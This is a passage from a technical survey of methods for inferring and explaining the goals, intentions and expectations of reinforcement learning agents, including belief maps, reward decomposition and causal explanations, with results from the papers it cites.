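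An agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, though making the score negative for agents that do worse than random would fix that. An agent that always makes the same move in the same state gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making exactly those moves, so the observer has to choose sensible outcomes to test. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the agent's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the score is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome, which makes it hard to tell means from ends. Finally, calculating the score requires running other policies in the environment, which an observer who can only watch cannot do.

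### Between the best and the worst policy

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on an icy road. An investigator may want to know whether the car was driving towards the collision or could hardly have avoided it. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) answer this by comparing the car's policy with the policies most and least likely to cause the collision.

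They use probabilistic model checking, a technique that computes exact probabilities from a complete model of the environment. For each state it gives the highest and lowest probability of a collision that any reasonable policy could achieve, P_max and P_min, and the probability under the car's own policy, P_car. Two measures follow:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention-quotient = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

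The scope of agency is how much the car's choices could change the chance of a collision, and the quotient is how far the car used that influence to make a collision more likely. The quotient for a whole trajectory is an average that gives more weight to states with more scope. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They then take a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

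In their simulated accident the quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18. Ice and a parked truck that blocked the view left the car little influence over what happened. The method therefore generated counterfactual cases, variations on the accident with more or less ice, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. They ran it on three different driving policies:

| Policy | Cases examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
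|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The three had been hard to tell apart in the original accident. Like the second key in the grid, the counterfactual cases put the agent in situations where different aims would lead to different behaviour.

The investigator needs the car's full policy and an accurate model of the road, not just a record of moves. The method also doesn't show what the car believed. A car that never brakes because it fails to recognise pedestrians might get as high a quotient as one that aims at them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results only as evidence of intention.

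### Intention without a model of the world

Whether such a car could intend anything depends on what intention is. According to the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Duff also proposed a test of failure, under which a person intends an effect if, at the time of acting, they would consider the action a failure without it. In the grid, an agent that has both keys but never reaches the exit has failed if it was seeking the exit, but succeeded if it was collecting keys.

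Many reinforcement learning agents are model-free, meaning they learn by trial and error which action to take in each state, without an explicit model for predicting what the action will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that the second condition doesn't exclude these agents, although it seems to. The paper compares them to people acting out of habit, who often act intentionally without deliberating. On this view, the reward stands in for wanting. The agent's training history, in which actions that tended to produce the result became more likely, stands in for the belief and for acting on it.

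They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, and suggest using the test of failure instead. Many model-free agents estimate how much reward will follow from each state, so one could look for a result whose absence would leave the agent with less reward than it estimated.

The treatment of wanting is the weaker part of the argument. CoinRun agents were rewarded only for getting the coin but later ran past it, so the reward is a poor guide to what an agent wants. The test of failure avoids this problem, but it requires access to the agent's value estimates, which may suggest a different goal than its moves do.

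Ashton and Franklin also conclude that explaining an agent's intention requires a model, even if having an intention does not. Someone has to work out what the agent's actions lead to and which results are necessary steps towards its aim. Ashton and Franklin count these steps as intended too, so an agent that seeks the exit also intends to pick up the key it needs to get there. The agent cannot do this analysis itself, and the person who does it would ideally have access to the agent's training environment.

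### When weak ability looks like weak intent

An agent that is trying to reach the exit but often blunders will get a low MEG score, as will one that isn't trying to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give two extreme cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks just like one wandering about. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good for reaching it.

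In these extreme cases, a score of zero should be read as a lack of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure. The scope of agency makes this explicit. The mouse cannot influence whether it ends up in the black hole, so the method of Cano Córdoba and colleagues would give no verdict.

Agents usually have some influence but little skill, so inferring their goals calls for a better model of how they fail. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent plans only a limited way ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. Their method keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, and drops guesses that no longer fit the agent's moves.

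They tested it in mazes much like the key-and-door grid, with coloured gems as the possible goals. In one, the agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and can no longer reach the gem. The method still infers that the blue gem was the goal. A quarter of the way through the trajectories from these mazes, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did so in 44%, even though it was given the trajectories in advance. Three quarters of the way through, the standard method was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%. So modelling limited planning helps mainly with recognising the goal early. All these tests used short lists of 3 to 20 possible goals.

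An observer who allows for mistakes can reconcile any behaviour with any goal by assuming enough incompetence. Measuring the agent's ability separately avoids this problem. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, that tests what an agent can do in controlled tasks, works out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compares its actual behaviour with that. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that jumps for the coin and lands in lava puts more of its ability into reaching the coin than one that could have made the jump but ran past. Arghal and colleagues report that the measure is distinct from performance in language models and carries over between tasks.

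### How precisely one can state a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper objection is that there may be no single correct description of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to have it later. Finer descriptions are always possible, and the same moves fit many of them. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a particular model fits a particular system.

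That may be enough to explain behaviour. A difference between two descriptions matters if they predict different behaviour somewhere the agent might be used, and an observer can then test it, for instance by swapping the cheese for another food. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

They also point out that these methods usually model a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other cannot tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would treat the second mouse as part of the environment. This works as long as the model correctly predicts how that mouse will react, which is hard when each mouse is trying to outguess the other.

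### When the agent is wrong about the world

Suppose someone unlocks the door in the grid, but the agent still goes to fetch the key. Its goal may be to collect keys, or it may be trying to reach the exit and believe that the door is still locked. The calculation at the start of this section would count the detour as evidence that the goal is to collect keys, because it assumes that the agent knows how its environment works.

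Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise may still be unable to predict what it will do outside its training environment. This holds even if the agent's choices follow from an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training.

In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but they favour different treatments for these new patients. The observer can't know which model the AI has learned.

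Bellot and colleagues calculate how much better or worse the AI could consider one treatment than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower limit on the other's advantage is above 0. In this example, the lower limits are −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other. If the AI is pursuing a stand-in for the patient's health that usually agrees with the real measure, the limits drop to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to the real measure, both limits are −1 and the AI's past behaviour doesn't help the observer. The same happens when the AI learns that the environment has changed but neither it nor the observer knows anything about how.

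These limits allow for every model of the world that fits the data, however strange, so an observer may do better in practice. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits tighten if the agent has also learned the effects of its actions in other environments, or if the observer knows something about what causes what.

Removing the door from the grid would help distinguish an agent that believes doors are always locked from one that collects keys, because only the key collector would still have a reason to fetch the key. Arghal and colleagues ran this kind of test with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal square. When there was no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Neither "seeks the exit"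 nor "collects keys" fully describes this agent, so an observer who considered only those two goals would have had to choose an incomplete description.

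## Showing what the agent expects to happen next

If an agent in the key-and-door grid fetches the key when the door is already unlocked, its moves alone don't show whether it is collecting keys or expects the door to be locked. Knowing what the agent expects to happen if it walks straight into the door would help. Here, "expects" means only that the agent's learned estimates predict it. A language-model agent can write this prediction in words, but most reinforcement learning agents have only numerical estimates.

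A Q-value is a forecast, but it leaves out most of the detail, such as when rewards will arrive and how likely they are. If an agent will receive 10 points at its third step and nothing else, its Q-value with a discount factor of 0.9 is 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. An agent that gets 8.1 points now and nothing later has the same Q-value, as does one with an 81% chance of getting 10 points now. Several methods keep more of this detail.

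### Where the agent expects to go

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, have the agent learn a second set of estimates alongside its Q-values. For each action in each state, the agent learns a belief map. The map records how often the agent expects to be in every state and take every action from then on, with later visits counting for less. This is the belief map for moving left at the start of the key-and-door grid, leaving out the entries that are 0:

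| Square in the middle row | Has the key? | Move | Expected discounted visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 3 (start) | no | left | 1 |
| Column 2 | no | left | 0.90 |
| Column 1 | yes | right | 0.81 |
| Column 2 | yes | right | 0.73 |
| Column 3 | yes | right | 0.66 |
| Column 4 (doorway) | yes | right | 0.59 |

Unlike the Q-value of 5.90, the map shows the trip to the key and back.

The agent learns the map in the same way as its Q-values. When action a takes it from state s to state s′ and earns a reward r, it makes two updates:

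Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here H(s, a) is the belief map, α is the learning rate and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. So the agent counts visits in the belief map update the same way it counts reward in the Q-value update.

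The map and the Q-value are consistent if multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[state, action] × R(state, action)

In the grid, only the last move earns a reward, so the sum is 0.59 × 10, or 5.90.

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this condition holds throughout training if all the estimates start at zero. Both sides of the equation are 0 at the start. For the inductive step, they assume the condition holds before an update, multiply each entry in the update for H by its reward, and add up the results. The term 1(s, a) becomes r, and by assumption the two belief maps become Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a\*). This gives the update for Q, so the condition still holds afterwards. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, and that both updates use the same experience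 and learning rate.

The first step of the proof fails for deep networks. A network starts with random weights, so its Q-values and belief maps don't initially match. Later updates may not restore the match exactly, because adjusting a network for one state also changes its output for others.

Researchers can still check how closely the condition holds after training, but this check is weak when rewards are rare. Only one entry in the grid's map has a reward, so a map that left out the key would pass as long as the entry for the last move was 0.59.

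Belief maps also take a lot of memory, because each state-action pair has its own map of all the pairs. With 100 states and 4 actions, an agent has 400 Q-values but 160,000 map entries. Because of this, a NeurIPS reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) asked for a test in a larger environment.

Belief maps and the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, both predict discounted future visits to states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how later work extended the successor representation to continuous environments. Successor features, for example, add up chosen features of future states instead of counting visits to each state. This saves memory, but the forecast covers only those features.

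A belief map is also ambiguous about time. The 0.81 in the table means the agent is certain to make that move two steps later. In an environment with chance events, it could also mean a 90% chance of making the move one step later.

### When the agent expects its rewards

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition, which keeps the timing of expected rewards by replacing the Q-value with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and the last is the total discounted reward it expects after that. With N = 3, the agent that gets 10 points at the third step has the list [0, 0, 8.1, 0], while the one that gets 8.1 points now has [8.1, 0, 0, 0]. Each list adds up to the agent's Q-value of 8.1, so the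 agent can still choose its actions by comparing totals.

In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The lists of expected discounted rewards at each step are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. The lists show that the drone prefers the coins only because it can start collecting them sooner.

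To learn these lists, the agent uses the fact that a reward two steps away from the next state is three steps away from the current one. After a move, it finds the action with the highest total in the next state. Suppose N = 3 and the list for that action is [x₁, x₂, x₃, x_rest]. The target for the current list is then

[r, γx₁, γx₂, γ(x₃ + x_rest)]

Training reduces the squared error in each entry separately. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the total, the individual entries didn't converge to the right values. Many different lists have the same total, just as many belief maps fit the same Q-value.

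The list has to be long enough to be useful. With N = 3, the list at the start of the key-and-door grid is [0, 0, 0, 5.90], which shows little more than the Q-value does. Longer lists need more network outputs, so Towers and colleagues also propose grouping the steps. With five steps per entry, six entries cover 30 steps, but with less precise timing.

They tested the method by retraining existing Atari agents. A new network first learned from the original agent's recorded play for 1 million steps, then played for another 4 million. With N = 25, the scores were:

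| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

So retraining didn't reduce performance in these three games. The slightly higher scores may be due to the extra training, and they come from a single random seed. Retraining took around 7 hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% slower than ordinary training.

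A less obvious drawback is that the forecasts describe the new agent, not the original. The new agent's Q-values ended up close to the original's, but the two may still act differently in some situations, and the forecasts don't explain what the original does in those. The forecasts are closely tied to the new agent's behaviour, because it chooses actions by adding up the same numbers that an observer sees.

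In one Space Invaders frame, the agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often it can hit an alien. Training capped each reward at 1 point, so each forecast can be read as a probability. The agent gave high probabilities to hits 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the fourth expected hit over steps 30 to 40. Since the forecasts are only averages, this spread could mean one hit at an uncertain time or several unlikely hits.

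Towers and colleagues also made separate saliency maps for individual expected rewards, which an ordinary saliency map would combine. In a Breakout frame, the ball mattered most for the reward expected at the next step, and the bricks mattered more for the reward expected 40 steps later.

### When the agent expects a particular event

A list of rewards doesn't show what earns them. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose outcomes to forecast, such as "the taxi picks up the passenger". It then estimates the expected outcome at each future step. For an event like this pickup, that is the probability that it happens at that step.

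The agent has already finished training, and its policy stays fixed. A separate program, the explainer, learns F_h(s, a), the expected number of times the event will happen within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each move, the explainer shifts its estimate towards

o + F_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where o is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state, and F₀ is always 0. The probability that the event happens at step h is then

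F_h − F_{h−1}

If the agent moves left at the start of the grid, F₁ to F₅ are 0 and F₆ is 1 for the event "reaches the exit". The agent therefore expects to reach the exit at the sixth step.

The explainer needs the action the policy would take next, but it can learn from random exploration, including actions the agent would avoid. It can therefore be used to compare what would follow from each action. The shifting rule in Temporal Reward Decomposition also works with exploratory data and learns each step directly, although Ruggeri and colleagues argue that learning the probability for each step directly would require data from the agent's own policy.

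They tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel. Every attempt to move uses one unit of fuel, and traffic blocks one attempt in ten. The taxi earns 10 points for the pickup and 20 for the drop-off. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for running out of fuel.

With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, the taxi would probably refuel between steps 4 and 12, and the pickup and drop-off would follow from step 18 onwards. The forecasts therefore showed how much fuel the taxi needed before it would attempt the trip without refuelling.

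In another state, the taxi moved south, and the method compared this with moving east. After a move south, the pickup was most likely at step 2 and the drop-off at step 7, but the taxi had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. After a move east, it would refuel first. The forecasts showed a similar risk on both routes, so the shorter route south was preferable. A designer who expected the detour to be much safer could then change the penalty or investigate why the risk remained so high.

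These forecasts treat each event and each step separately, which can hide how events depend on each other. Even with 10 units of fuel, the taxi had some chance of refuelling, because it would head for the petrol station if traffic delayed it early on. The probabilities show that refuelling is possible, but the reader has to work out that it depends on traffic.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the forecasts with exact probabilities, which they could calculate because they knew all the rules of the simulation. The mean squared errors were tiny, at most about 0.0006. The largest individual errors were not:

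| Event | Largest error, actions the agent chose | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel or acting invalidly | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

They conclude that the explanations are reliable. That seems right for a typical forecast, but many events have a probability near zero at most steps, which keeps the average error low. The errors were often largest for the actions the agent didn't choose, and comparisons between actions depend on those forecasts. The explainers also tended to underestimate probabilities, because all the estimates started at zero and each was trained on the estimate for a shorter period.

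Each explainer trained for 5 million steps, ten times as many as the policy, and predicted only 30 steps ahead. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually become correct if the explainer keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. But the proof, like the experiment, covers only explainers that store a separate number for each state and action. It doesn't cover deep networks, where an error in one estimate can carry over to all the estimates that reach further ahead.

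### Recovering the forecast after training

Yau and colleagues claim that no general method can produce explanations like theirs after training, so the agent has to collect the information while it trains. Their proof covers only methods that start from the Q-values alone, so it does not conflict with the work of Ruggeri and colleagues, who produced forecasts for a policy that had already finished training.

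The proof relies on a counterexample with two equally good routes. In a simple version, an agent presses a button and lands in either a red room or a blue room. Each room leads to its own corridor, where the agent's third step earns 10 points. In one world the button always leads to the red room, and in another always to the blue room. The Q-values are the same in both worlds: 8.1 for pressing the button, 9 for leaving either room and 10 for the last step in either corridor. But the belief maps differ because the agent visits different rooms, so no method that uses only the Q-values can produce the right map in both worlds.

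One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that a single counterexample shows only that recovery is sometimes impossible. The proof also doesn't apply to anyone with more information. Someone who can run the environment can press the button and see which room the agent lands in, and an explainer like the one for the taxi can learn this from new data.

However, new data show only where the button leads now. If someone has rewired it since training, pressing it won't reveal which room the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues are right that this information can be lost if nobody records it during training.

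Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that Q-values often do contain this information if the observer also knows the rewards and the policy. In an environment without chance events, the Q-value of an action equals the reward for arriving in the next state plus γ times the value of that state. The observer can calculate this sum for every possible next state and see which one matches the Q-value. In the button example, the red and blue rooms both give 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so the observer can't tell which one the agent expects. If the blue route led to 11 points instead of 10, the blue room would give 8.91, and only the red room would match.

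Letcher and colleagues prove that ties like this almost never occur when rewards are chosen at random in an environment with a finite number of states and no chance events. But designers rarely choose rewards at random. If an agent earns a reward only at a goal, any two states at the same distance from it have the same value. Adding a little random noise to the rewards before training almost certainly breaks the ties. The Q-values must also be accurate enough to distinguish the candidates.

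Chance events make recovery much harder. Suppose a win at cards is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A Q-value of −0.2 could mean a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, or an 80% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of losing. Letcher and colleagues prove that for some environments with chance events, no single reward function is enough to recover how the environment works, even if the observer has the Q-values for every possible policy and discount factor.

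Training the agent on several goals can solve this problem, because each goal gives the outcomes different values. In theory, this generally requires as many goals as states, but N − 1 goals are enough if each action has at most N possible outcomes and the observer knows what they are.

Letcher and colleagues often needed far fewer goals than the theory requires. In a small world of four connected rooms, 1 goal was enough when there were no chance events, 4 when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport. They also trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm, using just 4 target positions. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model of the arm's movements recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside that model could reach a target speed almost as well as possible, although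 the original agent had only practised reaching positions.

The recovered model can also reflect an agent's mistakes, since even inaccurate Q-values usually match only one model. But if the environment involves chance events, that model may contain impossible values, such as negative probabilities. The method requires an agent that learns Q-values and sees the full state. It is untested in very large environments with separate, countable states. The guarantees don't cover an agent that has learned to play one card game for one kind of reward.

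### Expectation and simulation

Anyone who can run the agent in its environment can see what it does next without these methods. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what a belief map adds if the agent's expectations are correct. The meta-review, which summarized the reviews, called it a major assumption that the agent's model differs from the real environment and asked for evidence that this happens in practice.

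Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get close to 21 and goes bust if their total exceeds it. The agent's belief map showed that it expected to go bust. Simulating many games would give the true probability of going bust, but the agent's expectation depends on the cards it happened to draw in training.

Suppose a player holds 13, with no ace that could count as 11. If every card from ace to king is equally likely, 5 of the 13 would take the total over 21, so the probability of going bust on the next card is 38%. An agent that had drawn a card here only three times and gone bust twice might estimate the probability at 67% and stop drawing, so it would never discover its mistake. The simulation would correctly give about 38%, but the agent's own estimate of 67% would explain why it stopped.

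A mismatch with simulation can also mean that the belief map itself is wrong. In cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, a deep network's belief maps differed from what happened in simulation. The agent may have had false expectations, or the network may have learned the map badly. One reviewer suggested building an agent with a known intention and checking whether its belief map matched. In response to the reviews, Yau and colleagues added an example in which the map revealed that the agent's expectations were wrong. Another reviewer replied that the example showed that researchers could construct such cases, but not that they were common.

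Simulation also has problems. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain agents, breaks a Q-value down over time by simulating the most likely future. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this kind for ignoring less likely futures. In the taxi example, the most likely ten-move trip has no traffic, but such a trip happens only 35% of the time. The earlier method also needs a complete model of the environment. If the agent has to learn that model, small errors accumulate with each simulated step.

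In the grid with the unlocked door, using both approaches would let the observer explain the agent's trip to the key without assuming that it collects keys. A simulation would show that the agent could reach the exit in two moves by going right. A belief map from training would show that the agent expects to bump into the door and then have to fetch the key.

That still wouldn't prove that the agent is seeking the exit, since a key collector trained in the same grid would also expect the door to be locked. A forecast includes everything the agent expects, whether or not it is part of the goal. The taxi, for example, expects to burn fuel as surely as it expects to deliver its passenger. This may be one reason people who saw reward forecasts for a Pac-Man agent correctly picked its goal from four options only 34.9% of the time in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal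 Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

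## Explaining why this action serves the goal

Someone who asks why an agent took an action wants to know which of its expectations affected the choice, and often why it didn't take a particular alternative. Researchers have two main ways to answer in terms of the goal. They can split the agent's expected reward by source, or trace a chain of causes from the action to the reward.

### Splitting the reward by source

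Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a path. The short route reaches an exit worth 10 points on the third move, but the first move crosses a hazard that costs 1 point. The long route is safe and reaches the exit on the fourth move. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's estimates are:

| | Exit | Hazard | Total (Q-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 7.3 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Short route | 8.1 | −1.0 | 7.1 |
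| Difference | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |

The agent takes the long route because it loses 0.8 by exiting later but avoids losing 1 point to the hazard. This trade-off is visible in the other columns but not in the totals, which show only that the agent prefers the long route.

This method is called reward decomposition. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use it to compare actions by their trade-offs. When there are many types of reward, they shorten the comparison to a minimum sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here, that set contains only the hazard.

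*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, with one type of reward for the gopher and another for the ground. In one state, moving left has estimates of 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground. Moving left while firing has estimates of 0.486 and 0.73. The agent prefers to move left without firing because the gopher estimate is 0.396 higher, which outweighs the ground estimate being 0.047 lower.

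To learn these estimates, the agent needs to receive each type of reward separately. After it takes action a in state s, it updates the estimate for each type c:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)]

Here r_c is the reward of that type, α is the learning rate, and a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state s′. Adding these updates over all types gives the ordinary update for the total Q-value. All types must use the same a′. Otherwise, the exit estimate could be based on the short route and the hazard estimate on the long one, and the total would match neither route.

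Splitting the reward doesn't have to make learning worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that agents in a highway driving simulation learned comparably well with and without it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward splitting to many agents that learn a policy directly as well as estimating values.

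### A mistake that the separate estimates revealed

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition with 124 people who had no training in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which each decision was to attack something in one of four parts of the map. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's estimate for each type of reward, or both.

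At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Those who had seen the bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who had not. But in comparisons between individual groups, only participants who saw both bars and maps clearly did better than those who saw neither.

The bars also revealed a mistake in the agent's estimates. The trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had any other option, yet it predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked allies because it was acting at random, and its estimates still included the chance of such attacks after the random moves had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

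Participants also tried to predict each of the agent's 14 decisions, with mixed results. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, the group with both bars and maps did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both complained of too much information.

### What reward decomposition leaves out

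Reward decomposition requires a reward that divides into named parts. In the key-and-door grid, the exit is the only source of reward, so the estimate for moving left has a single part, 5.90 for the exit, which is the same as the Q-value.

The estimates also don't show when a reward will arrive or which events will lead to it. Towers and colleagues treat the treasure chest and the coins in their drone example as two sources of reward. Splitting the Q-values by source would show that the drone goes down for the coins, but not that the timing of the rewards determines this choice. Towers and colleagues suggest combining this method with their forecasts over time.

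The named parts in reward decomposition are also parts of the training reward, which may not be what the agent pursues. The agent that hoarded keys in the maze was rewarded only for opening chests, so its estimates would all have come under "chests", however strongly it was drawn to keys. Within these limits, reward decomposition can be closely tied to the agent's choice. For example, the agent in the strategy game chose its actions by adding up the same numbers that people saw in the bars.

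### Following an action through to the reward

To explain why the agent goes to the key, an observer needs to know the steps between that action and the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) represents these steps in an action influence model. This model builds on the structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its direct causes. A structural causal model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In an action influence model, each arrow is also labelled with the action that makes the effect happen, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it. The variables that have no further effects represent rewards.

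Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine and attack. This is the chain that starts with building a supply depot:

workers → (build supply depot) → supply depots → (train marine) → army units → (attack) → destroyed enemy units and buildings

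Workers build the depot, depots and barracks together determine how many marines the agent can train, and marines destroy the enemy.

Listing every step in a large graph could overwhelm people. Madumal and colleagues therefore define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the action's immediate effect, the rewards at the end of the chain and the variables that directly cause those rewards. For the supply depot, this is the whole chain from the depots onwards, but in a longer chain it would leave out the middle steps.

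A "why not" question asks about an action the agent didn't take. Suppose an agent with one supply depot and two barracks builds another depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The method uses the equations to work out the conditions that would have made barracks the best choice, which here include having three depots. It then compares these conditions with the actual situation and keeps only the difference, which is that the agent has one depot instead of three. The explanation people read is that the agent prefers to build a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This wording leaves out the comparison between one depot and three.

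The researchers draw the arrows by hand and derive the equations from data recorded while the agent trains. In most of their tests, simple linear equations were accurate enough. They checked the models by using them to predict the agent's next action, assuming that it would choose the action with the biggest effect. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are continuous quantities that the method can't handle properly.

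### Testing causal explanations with people

Madumal and colleagues ran an online study with 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. Everyone watched five clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group received no explanations. Another was told which relevant variable an action was likely to increase. A third could ask "why" and "why not" questions and received causal explanations, and a fourth received more detailed versions. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

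| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The standard causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version did not. The gain is modest, from 4.2 correct predictions out of 8 without an explanation to about 5.5 with causal explanations. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 points.

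Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. Causal explanations scored higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). People didn't report understanding the agent significantly better, and their trust in it didn't differ significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

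### What the action makes possible

The same group then studied how people explain an agent's behaviour in their own words. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they collected 240 explanations from 30 people. Many referred to something the agent would do later. One participant, for example, wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers.

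Psychologists use the term "opportunity chain" for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. In the paper's example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. A distal explanation of an action includes the later action it makes possible. In the key-and-door grid, this explanation would include the fact that picking up the key lets the agent open the door.

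The method combines a small decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's choices, a recurrent neural network (a type suited to sequences) that predicts the later action, and a hand-drawn causal graph that supplies the goal. Suppose the agent trains a marine and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The earlier method would produce the explanation that training marines gives the agent more units, which it needs to destroy the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the army is smaller than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine makes an attack possible.

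The decision tree also lets the method answer "why not" questions by changing the state slightly until the tree picks the other action, instead of calculating when that action would be best. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, but the tree would choose to build barracks if there were fewer than two. This comparison reflects the agent's own choices as far as the tree imitates them correctly. The tree predicted the agent's next action better than the equations in all six environments tested, with 97.4% accuracy in StarCraft II and 68.0% for the two-legged walker.

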